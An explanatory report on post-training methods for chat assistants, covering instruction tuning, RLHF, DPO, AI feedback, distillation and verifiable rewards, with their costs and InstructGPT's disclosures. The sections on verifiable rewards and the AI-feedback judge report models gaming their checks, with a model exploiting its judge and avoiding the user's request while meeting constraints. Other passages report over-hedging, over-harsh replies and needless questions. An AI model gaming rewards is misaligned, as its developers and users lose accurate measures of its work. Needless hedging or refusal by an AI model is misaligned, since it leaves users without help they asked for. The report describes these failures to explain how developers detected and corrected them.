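# Post-training chat assistants: methods, costs and the gap between promised and observed conversation

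## What it means to post-train a chat assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pre-training, they run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts each next token well. Post-training is all the training they then apply to the resulting base model to make it usable as an assistant.

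### One prompt, two answers

In January 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which compares how a base model and a post-trained model answered the same request: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The base model, GPT-3 from 2020, replied with four more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained, explained that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

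GPT-3 was predicting likely text, as it was trained to do. On a web page, a line like that request may well appear in a list of similar lines, so more of them is a likely continuation. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A model trained only to predict the next token treats a request like any other text, and its training does not reward answers for being true or useful. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models also reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse.

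A base model can also produce the right fact and still make a poor assistant. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the text "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

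The moon-landing example slightly overstates the effect of post-training, because GPT-3 was given the request with no worked examples. Someone who knows how base models work can put a few before the request, which makes an answer the likely continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, measured how much this helps. Raters, people paid to write or judge answers, preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. Prompting therefore closes part of the gap, but only for users who know how to do it. GPT-3 sometimes answered without worked examples, but on one question about a piece of code it did so in only about half of the attempts, which is too unreliable for a product for the general public.

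### The stages

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects demonstrations, which are instructions paired with example answers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers.

In the next stage, preference learning, raters or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses these preference pairs to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scores the assistant's answers. Newer methods skip the reward model.

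In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts an arithmetic problem or a programming task, a program checks and scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A rollout is an answer the model generates for scoring in either kind of reinforcement learning.

One practical reason to put demonstrations first is that reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to small reinforcement learning runs, describes a model that was supposed to learn to use a search engine. Its early queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and got the same score, which left nothing to reinforce. After a short round of instruction tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and the model could start learning.

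The order of the later stages is less settled. ZAYA1-8B, a language model built for reasoning, went through three stages of reinforcement learning devoted almost entirely to problems with automatically checkable answers. Chat, style and general instruction following were left to a fourth and last stage. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the developers wanted to get as much ability as possible out of the automatic checks before applying rewards for preference.

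Researchers disagree about how much an assistant learns in post-training and how much it brings from pre-training. OpenAI described the InstructGPT procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and noted that it took less than 2% of the computing and data of pre-training. Lambert holds a similar view of early post-training, but leaves open whether the far larger reinforcement learning runs of recent years teach new abilities. In Verma's small-scale test, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt by about two percentage points, but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The model thus became more reliable over a slightly narrower range of problems. Those runs used only a handful of processors, so they are weak evidence about the largest runs. The dispute still matters for any account of cost,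 because a post-training budget doesn't include what somebody already paid for the base model.

### What a developer pays for

The bill has seven main items: prompts, demonstrations, preference labels, generating text, updating the model, evaluation and staff.

Collecting prompts takes work, and a new project has no users to supply them. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had raters write prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything resembling an instruction. Later they used customers' requests, but first had to remove near-duplicates and personal information.

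A demonstration takes longer to produce than a preference label because the rater must write a whole answer instead of choosing between finished ones. Having a second rater check the labels is optional and costs extra. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, yet the company sent most comparisons to a single rater, citing cost. When a model writes the demonstrations or supplies the labels, much of this spending goes to computing instead of wages.

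Computing consists of updating the model and generating text. Every stage updates the model by adjusting its parameters using examples or scores. Reinforcement learning requires the most generation because the model must write a complete attempt before it can be scored, whereas instruction tuning uses existing answers. Verma reports that, at scale, generating these attempts, called rollouts, is the largest computing cost, followed by the updates. RLHF also requires training the reward model.

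Evaluation is a necessary part of post-training. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on a separate test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Without that test, the run would have looked like a success. Separate testing requires generating more text and takes more staff time, and where no program can judge the answers, it also means paying raters again.

Staff costs include the time researchers spend managing raters, as well as engineers' salaries. At OpenAI, researchers screened applicants for the rating work, wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

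All of these items recur in unreleased work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and finances of AI companies, therefore separates the final run, which produced the released model, from the experimental runs that prepared it. The same division applies to post-training, where a figure for the final run leaves out development compute, the computing used for trials, failures and comparisons.

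### Units, and the step to dollars

Published figures for computing use two kinds of unit, one of which counts arithmetic operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> of them. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations every second for a day, which is about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or roughly 10<sup>20</sup>. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) likens the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time.

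A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training. It does not measure how fast the chip is or how busy it was. To estimate the amount of arithmetic from GPU time, one multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use, and the fraction of top speed they actually reached, which OpenAI usually assumed to be a third. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, used two chips with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s each for five and a half days. At 33% of top speed, that is a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's operations directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI warned that the GPU-time method can easily be off by a factor of two, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

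A developer that uses 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common reference for prices, for ten days uses 100 × 10 × 24 = 24,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying that by a price per GPU-hour gives the cost in dollars, but the price is difficult to choose. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions with the median of 36 advertised rates from about the same week in October. The research firm SemiAnalysis keeps a longer record of average rents across the cloud market, which accompanies its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

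| Price used | Dollars per H100-hour | Bill for 24,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Market index, second half of 2023 (SemiAnalysis) | 2023 rate: 6.62 | $158,880 |
| Market index, January 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2.82 | $67,680 |
| Transactions, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $65,760 |
| Advertised median, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $84,720 |

The job and the chip are the same in every row. The cost falls by more than half between late 2023 and early 2026, and in a single month of 2026 it differs by almost $19,000 depending on whether it is calculated from list prices or from the prices agreed in deals.

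The rental price of chips is only a proxy for the cost of post-training. It rises when chips are scarce and includes the provider's profit margin. A company that owns its chips pays instead for servers, buildings and electricity, and its hourly cost depends on how many years the servers last and how much of that time they sit idle. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, so the price of the chips alone leaves out a large share of that cost. Rent also excludes the pay of raters and researchers.

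### Cost and competence

What does post-training cost, and does it deliver the conversational competence that developers claim and users expect?

No single kind of record gives the full cost of post-training. A developer's technical report may give the GPU-hours of the final run but omit failed runs. Company accounts include the failed runs but seldom divide spending by model or stage of training. Outside estimates fill the gaps with assumptions. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing expenses for 2024, it relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, and it had to combine training with research because nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI separated the two. Raters know what they were paid per hour and how much of their work was unpaid, but none of these documents include that information.

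Companies make large claims about their models' competence. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025 as putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", a phrase that Barolo cites as an example of how strongly companies are drawn to present their models as intelligent partners. Developers often offer raters' preferences as evidence, but the answer raters prefer is not necessarily more accurate. In OpenAI's own results, raters scored InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, well above versions of GPT-3 that had received instruction tuning alone. GPT-3 made up facts at a rate of 41% on customers' prompts. Instruction tuning alone reduced that rate to 8%, but InstructGPT's rate was 17%.

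Those judgements also mostly concerned single pieces of writing. Chat made up 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model, and text generation made up 45.6%. In a conversation, the user may reveal a need over several turns, or start from a false premise that the assistant ought to catch. Testing whether assistants cope with this requires conversations of many turns, and finding out which part of the training is responsible requires controlled experiments. Records of deployed systems can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. Only studies of users can establish what they expected.

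## The training methods and what each one uses up

Every post-training method makes a model more likely to produce some tokens and less likely to produce others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, expresses the main methods as one formula in which three things vary: where the training text comes from, what supplies the reward, and how strongly the reward raises or lowers each token's probability. Those choices also determine how much of the cost is wages and how much is computing.

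In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer with tokens $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns the answer probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Logarithms are natural, and a loss is a number that training reduces.

### Instruction tuning

For each token of a demonstration, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave it, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

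$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of an answer. The tokens add 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, for a total of 3.10, and the third has the largest effect on the training update.

Instruction tuning minimizes the same quantity that pre-training minimizes over ordinary text, so it needs new data but no new algorithm. It also takes little compute, because the answer already exists and the processor can evaluate all its tokens in a single pass, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token. Most of the money goes on the demonstrations.

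The loss treats every word of a demonstration as correct, and the demonstrations include no examples of what to avoid. The loss is also only a rough guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models started to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, with loss rising on examples kept out of training. Raters still preferred models trained for more passes, and OpenAI settled on 16.

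Some demonstrations have to fit the particular model. Reflection, the developer of an open-weight model called Beam (anyone can download its parameters), wanted examples of admitting ignorance, which no outsider can write without knowing what the model knows. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company asked an earlier version of Beam each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort. If no attempt was correct and most admitted ignorance, it kept an admission. If no attempt was wrong and most were correct, it kept a correct answer. About two thirds of the demonstrations were admissions.

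### Reward models

OpenAI built its reward model from an instruction-tuned model. It removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score for an answer.

Raters choose between answers instead of giving scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends only on the difference between their scores:

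$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted preference is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given a predicted preference of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training would then have pushed the scores towards and eventually past each other.

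Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the formula's result, so a score of 1.2 doesn't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Preference labels are the main expense, and asking raters to rank several answers produces more comparisons per task. Ranking $K$ answers implicitly compares every pair, which gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues gave raters between four and nine answers at a time, yielding between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, though. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, each answer appeared in as many as eight comparisons, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together solved the problem and reduced computation, because the model then had to process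 each answer only once.

A single score also assumes that quality has a single dimension. Reflection tested this by having annotators rate answers on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one underlying factor dominated the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, which supports using a single score. But Reflection had five annotators label each pair and averaged only the three who agreed most, which makes preferences look more uniform than they are.

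### RLHF with PPO

With a reward model in hand, the developer draws a prompt, has the assistant generate an answer, scores it, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the assistant as it was after instruction tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the assistant's own answers. If training has made an answer twenty times as likely as under the reference model, this logarithm is 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by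 0.3 points.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing an assistant that moves far from the model it started as. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so an assistant that gives very different answers can get high scores that don't reflect their quality. Without the penalty, the assistant may also settle on a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

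The reward arrives once, at the end of an answer that may run to hundreds of tokens. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for this stage, therefore trains another network, the value model or critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things turned out after token $t$ than the critic predicted. PPO then maximizes

$$\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)$$

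where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. The clip limits $\rho_t$ to a narrow band. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%, so a lucky score can't cause a violent change.

All this requires four models at once: the assistant, the reference model for the penalty, the reward model for the score and the critic for the prediction. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. Four models of that size take up 560 gigabytes, the entire memory of seven 80-gigabyte H100 chips, before training stores any intermediate results. The assistant and the critic each need much more than 140 gigabytes, because training stores extra numbers for every parameter it updates. Developers can save memory by using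 a smaller reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for assistants of up to 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. They also started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so it was the same size.

Every update needs freshly generated answers as well as memory. RLHF also lowered the scores of OpenAI's model on several public tests of reading and translation, so the company added more training, mixing some of the original pre-training text back in and rewarding the model for still predicting it well. This reversed most of the drop in scores without lowering raters' preference for the assistant.

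PPO is also hard to get working. The critic must score half-finished answers but is trained only on scores for finished ones, which the DeepSeek researchers cite as a difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available dialogue model trained by others with PPO, and could not find a prompt or setting that made it better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no post-training.

### Direct preference optimization

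DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model, a critic or any generation during training. The derivation starts from a known mathematical result. For any reward $r$, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, it takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so nobody can use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

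$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers and cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores. Let $h(y)$ be an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the assistant divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

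$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

At the start of training the assistant and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose the gap between the two log-ratios later reaches 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, the predicted preference is 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Each pair has a weight that shrinks as the model learns to predict the preference correctly, from 0.50 at the start to 0.38 in this example. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

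DPO needs only the assistant and the reference model, and both only evaluate existing text. Its computing needs are therefore closer to those of instruction tuning than to those of RLHF, and the preference pairs are the main expense. In DPO's first tests, on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and trouble.

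The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A difference of 5 can come from log-ratios of 2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, or from −1 and −6. In the second case, the model has become less likely to give the answer that the rater liked.

The pairs also become outdated as training changes the assistant, because they record judgements of answers that an earlier model wrote. DeepSeek's experiments show why this matters, although they used a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version took all the solutions from the starting model, and the other kept drawing new ones from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, when the current model was still similar to the starting one, but the version with new solutions did clearly better later.

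### AI feedback and written principles

The label in these formulas doesn't have to come from a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a model guided by 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They worked at Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, a helpful but unrestricted assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers then instruct the same model to criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first suggested an app and, after one revision, advised against doing it. Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had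 written the rest. The researchers then used the revised answers as demonstrations for ordinary instruction tuning.

The second stage produces preference pairs. The model from the first stage writes two answers, and a feedback model receives them as options A and B, together with a principle such as choosing the less harmful one. The researchers used the probability the feedback model gave each letter as the reward model's training target. If A got 70%, its target was 0.7, which worked much better than rounding it to 1. The rest of the process is the same as RLHF.

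The method still relied on human labour. The model made the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people made another 135,296 for helpfulness, 43% of the total. People had also trained the assistant that wrote the first answers. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it rarely dodged sensitive questions. With too much training, however, it became overly harsh or ended its replies with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

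Preference labels from models are attractive because they cost less than labels from people. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) estimates 5 to 20 dollars for a human label and less than one cent for a model's. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) paid about one cent for a complete synthetic pair, including generating the conversation and having a judge model vote on it 32 times.

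Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) replaces the earlier list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour the company wants, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic argues in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that a model which has learned the reasons will cope better with situations that no rule covers. Claude uses the constitution to write training data: texts that help a model learn it, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The same document can therefore supply data for both instruction tuning and preference learning. The announcement contains no measurements comparing the new approach with the old, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

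Reflection went further and had a judge model score answers during training. The judge compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer and returned one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. People no longer labelled the training data, but annotators had to check the judge every two weeks by comparing fresh answers to 200–300 prompts. These checks were necessary because the first version of the training improved for a while, then collapsed as Beam learned to exploit the judge. The judge also favoured long answers, so Reflection subtracted points for length. By the end, the company's automated comparisons predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters put the figure at 56.3%. The agreement is good, but the task was narrow because the training prompts for this reward contained only the first message of each conversation.

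### Distillation

In its simplest form, distillation is instruction tuning on demonstrations written by a stronger model, so the developer pays for generated text instead of a writer's time. Interconnects calls it "a fundamental part of successful post-training" and notes that researchers have grown less worried about breaking OpenAI's terms of service, which restrict using its outputs to train competing models.

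A student that only imitates finished texts has a problem once it writes alone. It has learned how to continue from the teacher's sentences, but must now continue from its own, including the bad ones. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write. The teacher then reads the student's text and supplies, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over all positions in the student's answers:

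$$L_{\text{distil}} = \text{mean}_t \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

A teacher's probabilities give the student far more information than a reward, which is one number for a whole answer. At every position, Beam's teachers supplied a probability for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Moving that much data between machines is impractical, so Reflection sent the teacher's much smaller internal values and recomputed the probabilities where it needed them.

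The method uses compute to generate the student's answers, 4,096 for each update of Beam, and to run the teacher on all of them. Running the teacher takes less compute than generating the answers because the teacher can process a finished text in one pass. The method needs no new human labels, but the student picks up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and somebody has to pay for the teacher first.

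### Verifiable rewards and group-relative scoring

In RLVR, the checking program replaces the reward model. In the simplest case, it gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert traces the name to the Tülu 3 project and the method's popularity to DeepSeek's R1 model.

Developers often combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced to get rid of PPO's critic. That network is typically as large as the assistant itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. In place of a prediction, GRPO uses a comparison. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

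$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all $G$ answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, about 1.73, and each failed one gets about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped formula. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are 0 and the computation is wasted, so a developer has to choose problems that the model solves only some of the time.

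RLVR and GRPO are separate methods, and each can be used without the other. RLVR determines where the reward comes from, while GRPO is a way of training the model on that reward. DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* (2024) used RLVR with PPO.

GRPO saves memory but requires more generation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it usually needs far more answers per prompt than PPO, because it scores each answer by comparing it with the others. DeepSeek generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for every question, or up to 65,536 tokens per question in a single round. The model generates each answer one token at a time, whereas the update can process a finished answer all at once.

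Generation therefore uses most of the computing. The Tulu 3 team trained the reward model for its smallest assistant in 72 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning that followed took 520 GPU-hours, and the run for the largest assistant took 11,776. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that generating rollouts used about five times as much computing as learning from them. Reflection divided processors in a similar proportion for Beam, at a much larger scale, with as many as 8,576 set up for generation and 1,920 for updates.

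Developers keep both groups of processors busy by having one write new answers while the other trains the model on the previous batch. The drawback is that the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the model may be updated several times while a long answer is being written.

Conversation makes each rollout use even more compute. In Beam's training on tool use, 59% of the tasks involved several user messages. These tasks used a simulated user and averaged about 13 turns and 30 calls to tools such as databases.

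The human effort goes into problems and checks. Reflection collected several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept about a million. For command-line tasks, it built an adversarial model to try to earn full marks without doing the work, and removed every task where the model succeeded.

The weakness of RLVR is reward hacking, in which a model passes the check but fails at the task. A program can verify that a reply has fewer than 100 words or avoids a forbidden word, but not that it helps the user. When Reflection rewarded Beam only for meeting such constraints, the model learned to avoid doing what the user asked. The company then gave the reward only if a judge model also found that the reply had addressed the user's request.

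Some conversational virtues fit the scheme if the developer chooses the rewards well. For short factual questions, Reflection gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Before this training, Beam reasoned its way to wrong answers on 41% of the test questions where it had admitted ignorance after briefer reasoning. The training reduced this figure to 12% by teaching Beam when to admit ignorance, without teaching it any new facts.

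### What developers combine now

Lambert divides the recent history of openly documented models into phases. In 2023, developers mostly used instruction tuning and tried to reproduce RLHF. They turned to DPO in 2024, to RLVR as part of longer training recipes in 2025, and to training agents over many turns in 2026. Developers more often added new methods to the earlier ones than replaced them. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, for instance, were trained with instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR.

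Two reports from 2026 describe a newer pattern, in which developers train specialist models and then merge them by distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four stages: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards across several subjects, separate training of twelve specialists for jobs such as coding and office work, and on-policy distillation of all twelve into one model. Beam, the model in the other report, had two teachers, one trained in coding, mathematics and search and the other in safety, instruction following and conversation. During the merger, only the first teacher supervised programming tasks and only the second supervised ordinary chat, while they split the instruction-following tasks equally.

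The split lets a developer tune conversation without affecting mathematics, but it requires training more models. The merger mostly worked for Beam. The merged model scored 79.3 on a test of instruction following, compared with 77.3 for its conversational teacher, but it fell from 43.4 to 40.2 on one of the coding tests. Reflection also worried that the model might behave like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. Putting hard reasoning problems inside chatty messages caused no significant loss of accuracy, but the models in these tests sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

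In all these recipes instruction tuning still comes first, since reinforcement learning needs some good attempts to build on. Reflection put that dependence into an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the answers, and its reward lies $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ grow at a rate proportional to

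$$g\, p\,(1-p)$$

A behaviour that never appears ($p = 0$) never grows. One that appears in half of the answers grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A companion equation for the reward, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in 318 training runs.

The same mechanism can amplify unwanted habits. In some of Beam's practice tasks, a simulated user withheld details so that the model had to ask for them. Beam learned to ask, but it also began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection had to add two more graders, one that penalized superfluous questions and another that penalized asking for clarification when the model should have answered. Each grader's weight depended on how often its flags matched human labels, so correcting the automated reward still required people.

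| Method | Human input | Computing pattern | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Written or selected demonstrations | One model evaluates finished text; light | Imitates everything in the examples and sees no bad answers |
| Reward model | Preference labels or rankings | One model evaluates finished answers; light | Unreliable for answers unlike those it learned from |
| RLHF with PPO | Preference labels, through the reward model | Four models in memory; constant generation | Unstable; the assistant can exploit the reward model |
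| DPO | Preference pairs | Two models evaluate finished answers; light | Pairs go stale; the preferred answer can also become less likely |
| AI feedback | Written principles and checks on the judge | A model generates and judges answers, then any preference method follows | Passes on the judge's biases; stock phrases after too much training |
| Distillation | Little that is new; people shaped the teacher | A teacher generates text, or reads what the student generates | Passes on the teacher's errors; merged skills may transfer incompletely |
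| RLVR with GRPO | Problems, reliable checks and vetting | Many rollouts per problem; generation dominates | Reward hacking; covers only what a program can check |

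## What developers disclose about data, raters and computing

Outsiders can count the inputs to post-training only where developers publish them. OpenAI published an unusual amount about InstructGPT in 2022. The project was small by current standards, but the paper covers raters, prompts, computing and rating instructions together, so it is a useful baseline for the less complete accounts that followed.

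### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used 12,725 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,207 for the reward model and 31,144 for PPO. The PPO prompts needed no human labels.

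People wrote less than the figure of 12,725 prompts suggests. Raters supplied 11,295 of them, but researchers made several prompts out of a single instruction by combining it with different worked examples. The demonstration answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Even with the examples that OpenAI set aside for validation, the answers total only about 620,000 tokens. Raters made more judgments than the figure of 33,207 suggests, because each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, for a total of about 199,000 to 1.2 million preference pairs.

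Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training it with PPO took 60. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

$$\frac{4.9}{3640} \approx 0.13\% \qquad\qquad \frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%$$

Together the two runs used 1.8% as much computing as pre-training. Raters preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the paper reports that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, about half GPT-3's rate. OpenAI's announcement gave a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT, 17%.

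Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of alignment, by which they meant getting a model to act as its users intend, was "modest relative to pretraining". They thought that spending more on alignment was a better investment for their customers' tasks than training larger models. The computing figures support the comparison with pre-training. OpenAI also included data collection and experimental runs in the comparison, but gave no separate figure for either, so readers cannot check that part.

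OpenAI hired a second group of raters, without a screening test, to check whether the results depended on the first group. The new raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the first group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Most training comparisons had only one rater, so OpenAI could learn little about disagreement from them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that more labels per example would have helped to find cases where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

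OpenAI also published excerpts from its rating instructions, which set different priorities for InstructGPT's training and evaluation. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The instructions to raters may also explain InstructGPT's habit of hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model then learned to favour them too.

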